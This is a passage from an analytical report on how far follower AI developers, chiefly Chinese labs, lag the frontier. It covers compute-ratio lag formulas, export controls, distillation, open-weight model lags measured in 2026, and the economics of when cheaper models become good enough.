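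The growth rate can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. When the rate changes, each period has to be calculated separately. A follower that grows tenfold in its first year and at a rate of thirtyfold per year after that will grow 100-fold in 1.7 years, compared with 2 years at a steady tenfold rate.

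### Turning a compute ratio into a lag

Suppose now that both sides' effective compute grows by the same factor *g* and that the leader has *r* times as much as the follower. When the leader reaches a threshold, the follower still has to grow *r*-fold, so the lag is

lag = ln(*r*) / ln(*g*)

| Compute ratio | Lag at 3-fold yearly growth | At 10-fold growth | At 30-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
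| 10 to 1 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| 100 to 1 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 16 months |

Faster shared progress shortens the lag even if the compute ratio stays the same. A leader with ten times the compute is two years ahead in a slow-moving field and eight months ahead in a fast one. Buying enough compute to lengthen the lag is expensive, because doubling the lag requires squaring the ratio. At tenfold annual growth, the leader needs ten times the follower's compute to be one year ahead and 100 times to be two years ahead.

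The formula also gives the growth rate needed for a given lag. Chinese models trail by seven months on average. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute to stay within that lag, its effective compute would have to grow about 52-fold a year. This is near the top of the range in the earlier table, which suggests that either algorithms are improving very quickly or followers don't have to supply all the compute needed to develop each ability.

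### A leader that pulls further ahead

Leaders often grow faster than followers. Take a threshold that needs 100 times the follower's present effective compute. The follower grows tenfold a year. The leader starts with ten times as much and grows thirtyfold. In units of the follower's present effective compute:

| Time | Follower | Leader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 months | 4.8 | 100: crosses | 21 |
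| 1 year | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| 2 years | 100: crosses | 9,000 | 90 |

The leader's relative compute lead has grown ninefold by year 2, but the follower still reaches the threshold exactly when it would have if the leader's compute had not grown.

When growth rates differ, the lag depends on the ratio when the leader crosses the threshold and on the follower's growth after that. Here it is ln(21) / ln(10) years, or about 16 months. If the leader had grown only tenfold a year, it would have crossed after a year and had the ability to itself for 12 months. Its faster growth extends that period by four months, entirely because it crosses sooner.

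### What does move the follower's date

Taking away a follower's chips delays it, but by less than the size of the cut might suggest. A follower that grows tenfold a year and loses half its compute reaches the threshold less than four months later. Limiting its growth delays it more. Suppose its yearly growth factors are 2.5 for spending, 1.5 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, as in the third row of the first table. If controls prevent it from spending more each year but still let it buy better chips, it needs 3.1 years instead of 1.9. If its stock of computing power can't grow at all, it needs 4.2 years, because algorithms keep improving on the chips it has.

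Export controls have left China's chip industry far behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as its American rival Nvidia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) report that one of Huawei's largest data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the biggest American one and will probably stay far behind until at least 2028. But a follower can also import chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that proposed changes to export rules could shrink the resulting gap in chip performance from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If a follower's total compute rose by the same proportion, it would reach the threshold about ten months earlier, assuming tenfold annual growth. The effect would be smaller for a follower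 that already had other chips.

A shortage of chips can also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concludes that hardware controls will slow this progress but probably not stop it, because some improvements work even on small models.

Secrecy about algorithms has a similar but often weaker effect. Suppose the follower has been using the leader's methods as soon as they appear, and the leader starts keeping each one secret for six months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the follower loses a factor of 1.7 in effective compute. This delays it by only about three months, because its spending and hardware keep growing in the meantime. A lasting slowdown would delay it longer. If the follower's algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, it would reach the threshold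 about nine months later.

### When the requirement is wrong

The date when the follower reaches the threshold also changes if the forecaster has misjudged how much compute the threshold requires. The table repeats the example of the tenfold follower and the thirtyfold leader with compute requirements ten times lower and ten times higher.

| True requirement, as a multiple of the follower's present effective compute | Leader crosses | Follower crosses | Lag |
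|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Now | 1 year | 12 months |
| 100 | 8 months | 2 years | 16 months |
| 1,000 | 16 months | 3 years | 20 months |

A tenfold error moves the follower's date by a year but the lag by only four months, because it moves the leader's date too. Someone preparing defences before the follower arrives therefore faces more uncertainty than someone estimating how long the leader will be alone. The error matters more when growth is slower, moving the follower's date by 2.1 years at threefold growth.

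It is easy to misjudge the compute a capability requires by a factor of ten. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours to train. About five months later, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it after a final training run of 2.8 million hours on less powerful chips. Even if algorithms improve tenfold a year, five months of progress explains only a factor of 2.6. The rest of the gap suggests that Llama had used more compute than it needed. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched a leading open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. A follower whose compute grows tenfold a year would reach a threshold 1.7 years sooner if it needed 50 times less compute.

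A small error in the capability threshold can produce a large error in the estimate of compute needed to reach it. In an older projection by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a training budget of $100 million gave a model whose programs passed their tests about 75 per cent of the time. A budget of $1 billion would have raised this to 80 per cent, and $1 trillion to 90 per cent. A forecaster who moved the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent would therefore have had to multiply the estimated budget by a thousand. The projection soon proved too pessimistic, because users had already got higher pass rates from existing models by using them more inventively.

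Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, if errors fall in line with a standard formula for loss. If compute grows tenfold a year, that takes nearly two years. But halving the error rate at each step should also double METR's time horizon, and recent doublings have taken only three and a half months. The formula therefore seems to greatly overestimate how much compute a more reliable agent needs.

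One likely reason is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Afterwards, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength at the end of pretraining but does not depend on the later stage. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, and much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, o3 is 0.74 points ahead. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress that pretraining loss would not have predicted.

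The uncertainty is greater for abilities no model has yet. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the compute needed for AI that would transform the economy, but treats the result as an upper bound that could be too high by a few orders of magnitude. If a follower's compute grows tenfold a year, each order of magnitude adds a year of uncertainty about when it will reach the threshold.

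A forecast should therefore give a range of dates. If the requirement in the example could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and the follower's growth could be anywhere from 4.5-fold to 50-fold a year, the follower could reach the threshold between seven months and 4.6 years from now. A leader that planned around the central estimate of two years could be caught unprepared, or could spend heavily on a delay it did not need.

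### Paying for inference instead of training

A follower can sometimes do a task before it can train a model that does it reliably, by letting a weaker model reason for longer or by having it try many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. Suppose a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time, its attempts are independent, and the follower can recognise a correct answer. Fourteen attempts then give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 50 give a 92 per cent chance. Repeated attempts work for computer programs, which tests can check, but much less well for business plans, because it is hard to tell which of 50 plans is good.

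Real gains from repetition are usually smaller than this. Fogelson and colleagues describe a common pattern in which performance rises predictably over a wide range of inference compute and then flattens, partly because tests mix easy questions with ones the model almost never gets right, however often it tries. Extra inference compute has also brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon. A follower can therefore use extra inference compute to lower the training requirement by only a limited amount.

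The amount of training compute that longer reasoning replaces varies. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models needed about a tenth of the training compute to reach a given score on two science and mathematics tests. A follower whose compute grows tenfold a year would therefore reach that score a year sooner. But the gain came from a new kind of training as well as from longer reasoning, and Epoch AI's own estimate of algorithmic progress already tries to include such advances. Subtracting another year from a date based on Epoch AI's own estimate would count them twice.

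The follower pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time it uses the ability. Suppose a model with ten times the follower's present effective compute can do a task in 100 attempts, and one with 100 times as much can do it in a single attempt. A follower whose effective compute grows tenfold a year gets the first model after one year and the second after two. During the year in between, it can do the task but has to pay for 100 attempts each time. If the price of inference falls fivefold each year, then in just under three years 100 attempts will cost as much as one does now.

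That price can rule out everyday work. A company that wants to process a million invoices a day can't pay for 100 attempts at each one, but an attacker who needs to break into one valuable network may be willing to pay for thousands. A commenter on Scher's post thought that inference costs matter for ordinary work but agreed that they would hardly matter for a catastrophically dangerous task. A follower may therefore cross the same threshold a year or more earlier for a few important uses than for routine ones, so forecasters have to specify which kind of use they mean.

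## How followers gain cheaper access and how far behind they are

A follower rarely needs as much compute as the leader used to reach the same capability. It can develop more efficient methods, copy the leader's, distil a stronger model, or download an open-weight one. Savings that both sides share leave the follower's lag unchanged. For this reason, Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute looked for savings that go mainly to the follower.

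### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives followers a reason to economise. Chinese developers make heavy use of quantisation, which stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers to save memory. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes how Alibaba can halve memory use this way without losing performance, and how Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also uses quantisation during training. Followers can also afford to risk untested designs, because a failed training run costs them less than it would a leader whose runs are many times larger.

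Leaders have bigger advantages in inventing new methods. Finding out whether a method works takes large experiments, and leaders can run more of them. They can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer came from Google and the first reasoning model from OpenAI, and neither company was short of compute. When a follower publishes a more efficient method, the leader can adopt it too. Epoch AI concludes that invention doesn't favour followers and may well favour leaders.

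### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods pay off only in large training runs. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call these advances compute-dependent. A compute-independent advance saves about the same proportion of compute at every scale. They measure the saving as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute needed without the advance / compute needed with it

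A gain of 2 means a developer gets the same result with half the compute. A gain below 1 means the change makes training less efficient.

Sanderson and colleagues tested five changes on two small language models, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps on the same web text and counted how many steps each modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. If a modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the modified model's best loss.

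| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention limits each token to drawing on some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention shares stored data between parts of the model to save memory. Both made the smaller model much less efficient but did little harm to the larger one. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, helped both models. FlashAttention, which rearranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory, hardly changed the number of steps but cut the larger model's training time by a third.

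These experiments are weak evidence that large runs gain more. Neither compute-dependent change had a measured gain above 1 even at 110 million parameters, and the largest open-weight models now have about 25,000 times as many. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half. If that decline continued at larger scales, these changes would help small developers more than big ones.

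The evidence for very large gains comes from published results. In translation tests from 2017, transformers matched earlier systems with 20 to 50 times less compute. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their network for each token. In his account of the same research, Josephson attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain in efficiency to compute-dependent advances. If he is right, whoever can run large experiments will find most of the important advances.

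The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though frontier training runs have grown and the world's compute can support fewer of them. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most outsiders have. Josephson's results cover only pretraining, so they don't show whether advances in reinforcement learning depend on scale in the same way.

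Methods that work better at larger scale probably put a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute at only a modest disadvantage. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so this follower trains at the scale the leader used about 17 months ago. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, bring their main benefits above about 10^23 operations, and DeepSeek trained V3 with around thirty times that. If a new method multiplies the leader's effective compute by 10 and the follower's by only 5, the leader's advantage rises from tenfold to twentyfold. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the follower's lag rises from 12 months to about 16. A university group that never reaches the necessary scale loses much more.

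### Copying what the leader found

Knowing that something can be done saves a follower much of the search for how to do it. When Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80 per cent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Similarly, several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's R1 took perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, although this comparison relies on a speculative figure for o1 from Epoch AI.

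Methods also spread through gossip and job changes, but in both directions, since leaders read followers' papers, examine their open models and hire their staff. Epoch AI cites economic research finding that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology spend 10 per cent more on research. The comparison with AI is loose, but a benefit of that size wouldn't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Copying also hasn't freed followers from doing their own research, as MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

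Copying also takes time. A company that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own. It can move faster by improving a model it already has. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is mainly the three-month-old Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

### Distillation

Distillation helps followers more than invention or copying does, because the leader has already paid for the stronger model. In the strict sense, distillation means training a weaker model on the probabilities that a stronger one assigns to every possible next token. Outside companies usually see only the stronger model's finished text, and people now call training on that text distillation too.

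In the clearest example, DeepSeek used R1 to improve several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. This took about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. The table gives scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1's size includes only the parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
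| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model kept most of R1's ability. The smallest still did well on MATH, but on GPQA it scored only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. A follower that needs one narrow skill may therefore save far more compute than one that wants a good general model.

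Estimates for general models are lower. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

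Epoch AI's tentative conclusion is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several times over without closing it. The formula for the lag shows what such savings are worth when effective compute grows tenfold a year:

| Compute saved by distillation | Ratio that remains | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 months |
| 2-fold | 5 | 8 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 | 6 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 | 3 months |

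A moderate amount of distillation, enough for a threefold saving, would be enough to produce roughly the seven-month lag that Chinese models have averaged, though the match doesn't prove that distillation is the reason.

A follower cannot overcome every obstacle by distilling more text from the leader's model. A model that reasons well across many kinds of tasks also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to pay for itself. The leader can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers. Distillation is mainly a way to catch up, so a follower that wants to overtake the leader still needs better methods or more compute.

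### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. These might amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distilling American models on a large scale.

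Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) correctly replies that distillation is widely accepted in the industry. American companies distil their own models, but that doesn't show how much Chinese companies gain from distilling someone else's.

Direct evidence on that question is weak. Comparisons of the words and phrases that different models overuse suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. But Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, and is unsure how much weight to give these comparisons. Brookings considers distillation "likely only a partial factor", because Chinese companies publish technical reports on innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine.

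### Downloading a finished model

A follower that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for training but still needs hardware to run it, which can be a serious obstacle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at eight bits each they fill about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single chip can hold. Smaller models reach a given capability later but need less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

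Open-weight models favour followers even more than distillation does, because a leader already has better models. But the follower depends on somebody else's decision to publish, and companies change their minds. Meta championed open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek released R1, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed while publishing most of the others.

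An older or smaller model is often good enough. One commenter on *How far behind are open models?* had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The Qwen model automated much of the boring work, and its limits forced the commenter to keep understanding the code. The open model has already crossed the fixed threshold for that kind of use.

### Lags measured in 2026

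Anyone who relies on open-weight models has to wait for a closed model's abilities until an open-weight model matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this wait from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model to the day the developer published the open-weight model's weights. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed for comparisons over time.

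Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 had by then raised the frontier to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a better open model comes out. At their releases, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. American companies and the White House have acted against distillation since April 2026, but the two Kimi releases since then don't show a longer lag. Moonshot may have collected some of the training data before the crackdown, so the crackdown could still lengthen the lag.

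Epoch AI averages out these jumps. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better on Epoch AI's capability index. The average lag was four months, up from three in the years before. It would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to exceed the closed model's. The average gap in score was 8 points. Epoch AI also measured the frontier's recent pace at 14 points a year, which makes 8 points about seven months of progress, so six months is probably a better estimate of the lag than four.

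The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April and put about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then compared Zhipu's June model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Since 2023, the gap between Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

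News reports often give the gap in scores rather than in time. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for the 6 per cent figure, down from 9 per cent a month earlier. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. Such percentages are a poor guide to how long a follower takes to catch up. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8 per cent below the frontier and Ergo is 12 per cent below, yet Ergo's time lag is almost twice as long.

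Opinion on the trend has swung just as quickly. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3 had erased an expected US lead of 6 to 12 months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months as Chinese developers struggle with export controls, immature domestic chips and the crackdown on distillation. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, had already said the gap might be widening.

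The lag could reach nine months in the future, but December's public models are not yet that far behind. If Chinese developers advanced only half as fast as American ones, their lag would grow by six months a year, so a three-month lag would take a year to become nine. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and expects American data centres to widen the difference in compute. A growing lag is therefore plausible, but that forecast does not justify using nine months as today's figure.

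### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement about the lag comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro scored about as well as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek still acknowledged a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI estimated eight months because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained for.

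*How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of that difference could be an error, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own cloud servers, reproduced one of the developer's published results to check the set-up, and still found a large gap.

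A test can't show the lag when leaders and followers both score near the maximum. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on three school-level mathematics competitions, and it scored between 95 and 99 per cent, about the same as the best American models. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 42 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent.

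An average also depends on which skills it includes. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. K3 was strong on tests of AI agents and short coding tasks, which make up 58 per cent of the first index. It also matched the best American models at writing fast code for AI chips. But it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the frontier in hacking.

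Most published lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, but a planner usually wants to know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides advance at the same steady pace. If the follower is 8 points behind and the leader gains 14 points a year, the published lag is about seven months. But if the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need almost ten months to reach today's frontier.

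Unreleased models make the backward-looking figure too short. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and leading companies may have better ones in private. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, the model it released to everyone in June. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro later passed Fable 5. The lag for that level of ability depends on which event starts the clock:

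| Anthropic has the ability | Date in 2026 | Time until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can use Mythos Preview | 24 February | 8.3 months |
| Selected partners can use it | 7 April | 6.9 months |
| The public can use Fable 5 | 9 June | 4.9 months |

These figures are approximate because they combine results from two indexes. They still show that a company worried about competitors' products and a government worried about a rival's secret research should use different lags for the same pair of models. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would need 8.6 months from April to match Mythos Preview. If the two Anthropic models are equivalent, Moonshot took less than seven months.

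### Reading the lag for one threshold

The average lag can be badly wrong for a particular ability. Measuring the lag for a single threshold requires a test that resembles the task and a score that would be good enough. The lag is the time from when one of the leader's models first reaches that score to when one of the follower's does. *How far behind are open models?* applies this method to many scores on each benchmark. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several of them in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

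PortBench shows how an average lag can mislead. Suppose a company wants a model that passes at least 55 per cent of the tests when it moves a program to a new language. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, scored 60 per cent. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in mid-June, scored 42 per cent. By then, the lag at this threshold was more than four months and still growing. If the company had needed only 40 per cent, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would both have been good enough.

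If a follower has not yet crossed a threshold, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum for its lag. Leaving such cases out makes followers look closer than they are, because the thresholds they have not crossed tend to be the hardest. A short lag at one level also doesn't imply a short lag at the next. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while Fable 5, which was already out, scored 60.

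Developers can also change one ability without changing the average much. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's skill at writing software exploits before releasing it. The model's overall lag would therefore be a wrong estimate of its lag in hacking, even if the index were perfect.

A follower's lag must be measured up to the date when that follower can use the capability. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 24 October and published the weights eleven days later. A business that only needed answers could use the service immediately, but a state that wanted to run the model in secret had to wait for the weights and then find enough chips for it.

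## Economic usefulness and the amount of AI each side can run

An insurer that wants AI to settle small claims needs a model that makes few enough mistakes and costs less than its staff. Such a model saves the insurer the same amount whether or not someone else has a better one. Paid work therefore seems to have a fixed capability threshold, which a follower can cross with a model some months behind the frontier. But the leader can settle more claims because it has more chips to run its model on.

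### When a model is good enough

Suppose an insurer pays a person $20 to settle each claim, and assume for simplicity that the person never makes mistakes. A model settles a claim for 50 cents, but each of its mistakes costs the insurer $500. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, mistakes add an average of $25 to each claim, so the person is still cheaper. The model becomes cheaper once it is right just over 96 per cent of the time.

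The insurer could also pay a checker $2 per claim and send the claims that fail back to its staff at the usual $20 each. The table assumes the checker catches every mistake.

| How often the model is right | Cost per claim without a check | Cost per claim with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $50.50 | $4.50 |
| 95% | $25.50 | $3.50 |
| 97% | $15.50 | $3.10 |
| 99% | $5.50 | $2.70 |
| 99.9% | $1.00 | $2.52 |

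A company that checks a model's output still breaks even when the model is right only one time in eight. The threshold for economic usefulness therefore depends on how the company organises the work as well as on the model. A follower with cheap, dependable checks can start using AI much earlier than one that waits for a model it can trust unsupervised.

A better model still saves more. A follower whose model is right 97 per cent of the time pays $3.10 per claim with the check, while a leader whose model is right 99.9 per cent of the time can drop the check and pay $1. But the follower already saves $16.90 per claim, compared with the leader's $19, and no future model can save the leader more than another $1 per claim.

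*When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares language models to airliners, which got faster until the Boeing 747. Sixty years later, airliners still fly at about the same speed, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the extra cost and noise. Raffel suspects that a good enough language model is much smaller than today's largest.

The comparison with supersonic flight works for tasks that stay the same, such as settling a claim or finding a recipe. It works less well for people who hand over longer jobs as models improve, because the quality they need keeps rising. Supersonic flight also never became several times cheaper every year, whereas AI of a given quality has.

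### How quickly adequate AI gets cheaper

According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *The Price of Progress* finds the same rate of decline in customer prices. If costs fall by a factor of 5 a year, a task that AI does at three times the cost of a person becomes worth automating in about eight months. If AI costs thirty times as much, it takes just over two years.

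An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a much wider range of price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. For instance, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines came from the most recent year of data and may not last. The 5-to-10-fold range is also uncertain, because distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle in practice. An insurer that faces a $500 penalty for each mistake may not find a brittle model an adequate replacement, even if it matches the old score.

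*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks the price per token from 2020 to 2026 and finds much slower declines than Epoch AI does. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Flagship prices showed no clear decline, because models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that do not. One likely reason for the difference from Epoch AI is that an economy model in 2026 is much better than one in 2023, so the price of a class of model falls more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability.

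A buyer who always wants the newest flagship may therefore never pay less. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs 15 cents and 60 cents for the same amounts outside busy hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). The two models are not equally capable, but for a task that both do well enough, Anthropic's model costs about 67 times as much per token written at these prices.

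Leaders also cut the price of capabilities they already offer. OpenAI says its September 2026 model, GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*. A follower can benefit from such a cut without having a cheaper model of its own, as long as the leader will sell to it.

Some low prices may not last. Chinese developers are putting market share ahead of profit, and Zhipu lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million. But other companies also host open-weight models, and a host with no stake in the developer has little reason to sell below its own costs for long. If Zhipu raised its prices, customers could use the same model through another host.

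### Who has switched to cheaper models

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on Claude than on payroll. In June 2026 it switched to DeepSeek-V4, and its costs for running models fell by about 95 per cent. The success rate stayed the same, though answers were slightly slower. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers, who use them for routine work such as reviewing code and summarising documents. Its AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing.

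For companies like these, the cheaper model had crossed the threshold, and they saved money even though better models were on sale elsewhere. Both publicised their savings, though, so they are probably not typical.

Broader data show that open-weight models are heavily used but earn little revenue. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed almost 400 people in charge of AI at American companies with combined AI budgets of more than $4 billion. 凤凰网 reports that open-weight models accounted for 19 per cent of the tokens these companies used but only 4 per cent of their spending on models, down from 6 per cent a year earlier. Open models cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens and closed ones 70 cents, which is enough to explain the difference between the two shares. Chinese models received 89 per cent of the open-weight spending, or about 3.6 per cent of all spending on models.

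Chinese models look far more dominant on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In the week to 22 November 2026, the six Chinese models in its top nine handled 111 trillion tokens, and the three American ones 19 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* cautions that the service misses traffic on developers' own platforms, cloud services and consumer apps, so these volumes are not market shares. The totals also count a token from a tiny model the same as one from the best model.

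Cheap models do not necessarily reduce a company's total spending on AI. Ramp, which manages business expenses, tracks American firms that pay for platforms offering many models, including open and Chinese ones. These firms made up 5.8 per cent of AI-buying firms in June 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January. The typical firm in this group spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the typical AI buyer, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Heavy users probably have the most reason to look for cheaper models, so the figures do not show that cheap models caused the extra spending. But they suggest that companies use the savings to run more AI, in which case the supply of chips matters even for tasks that a cheap model can do.

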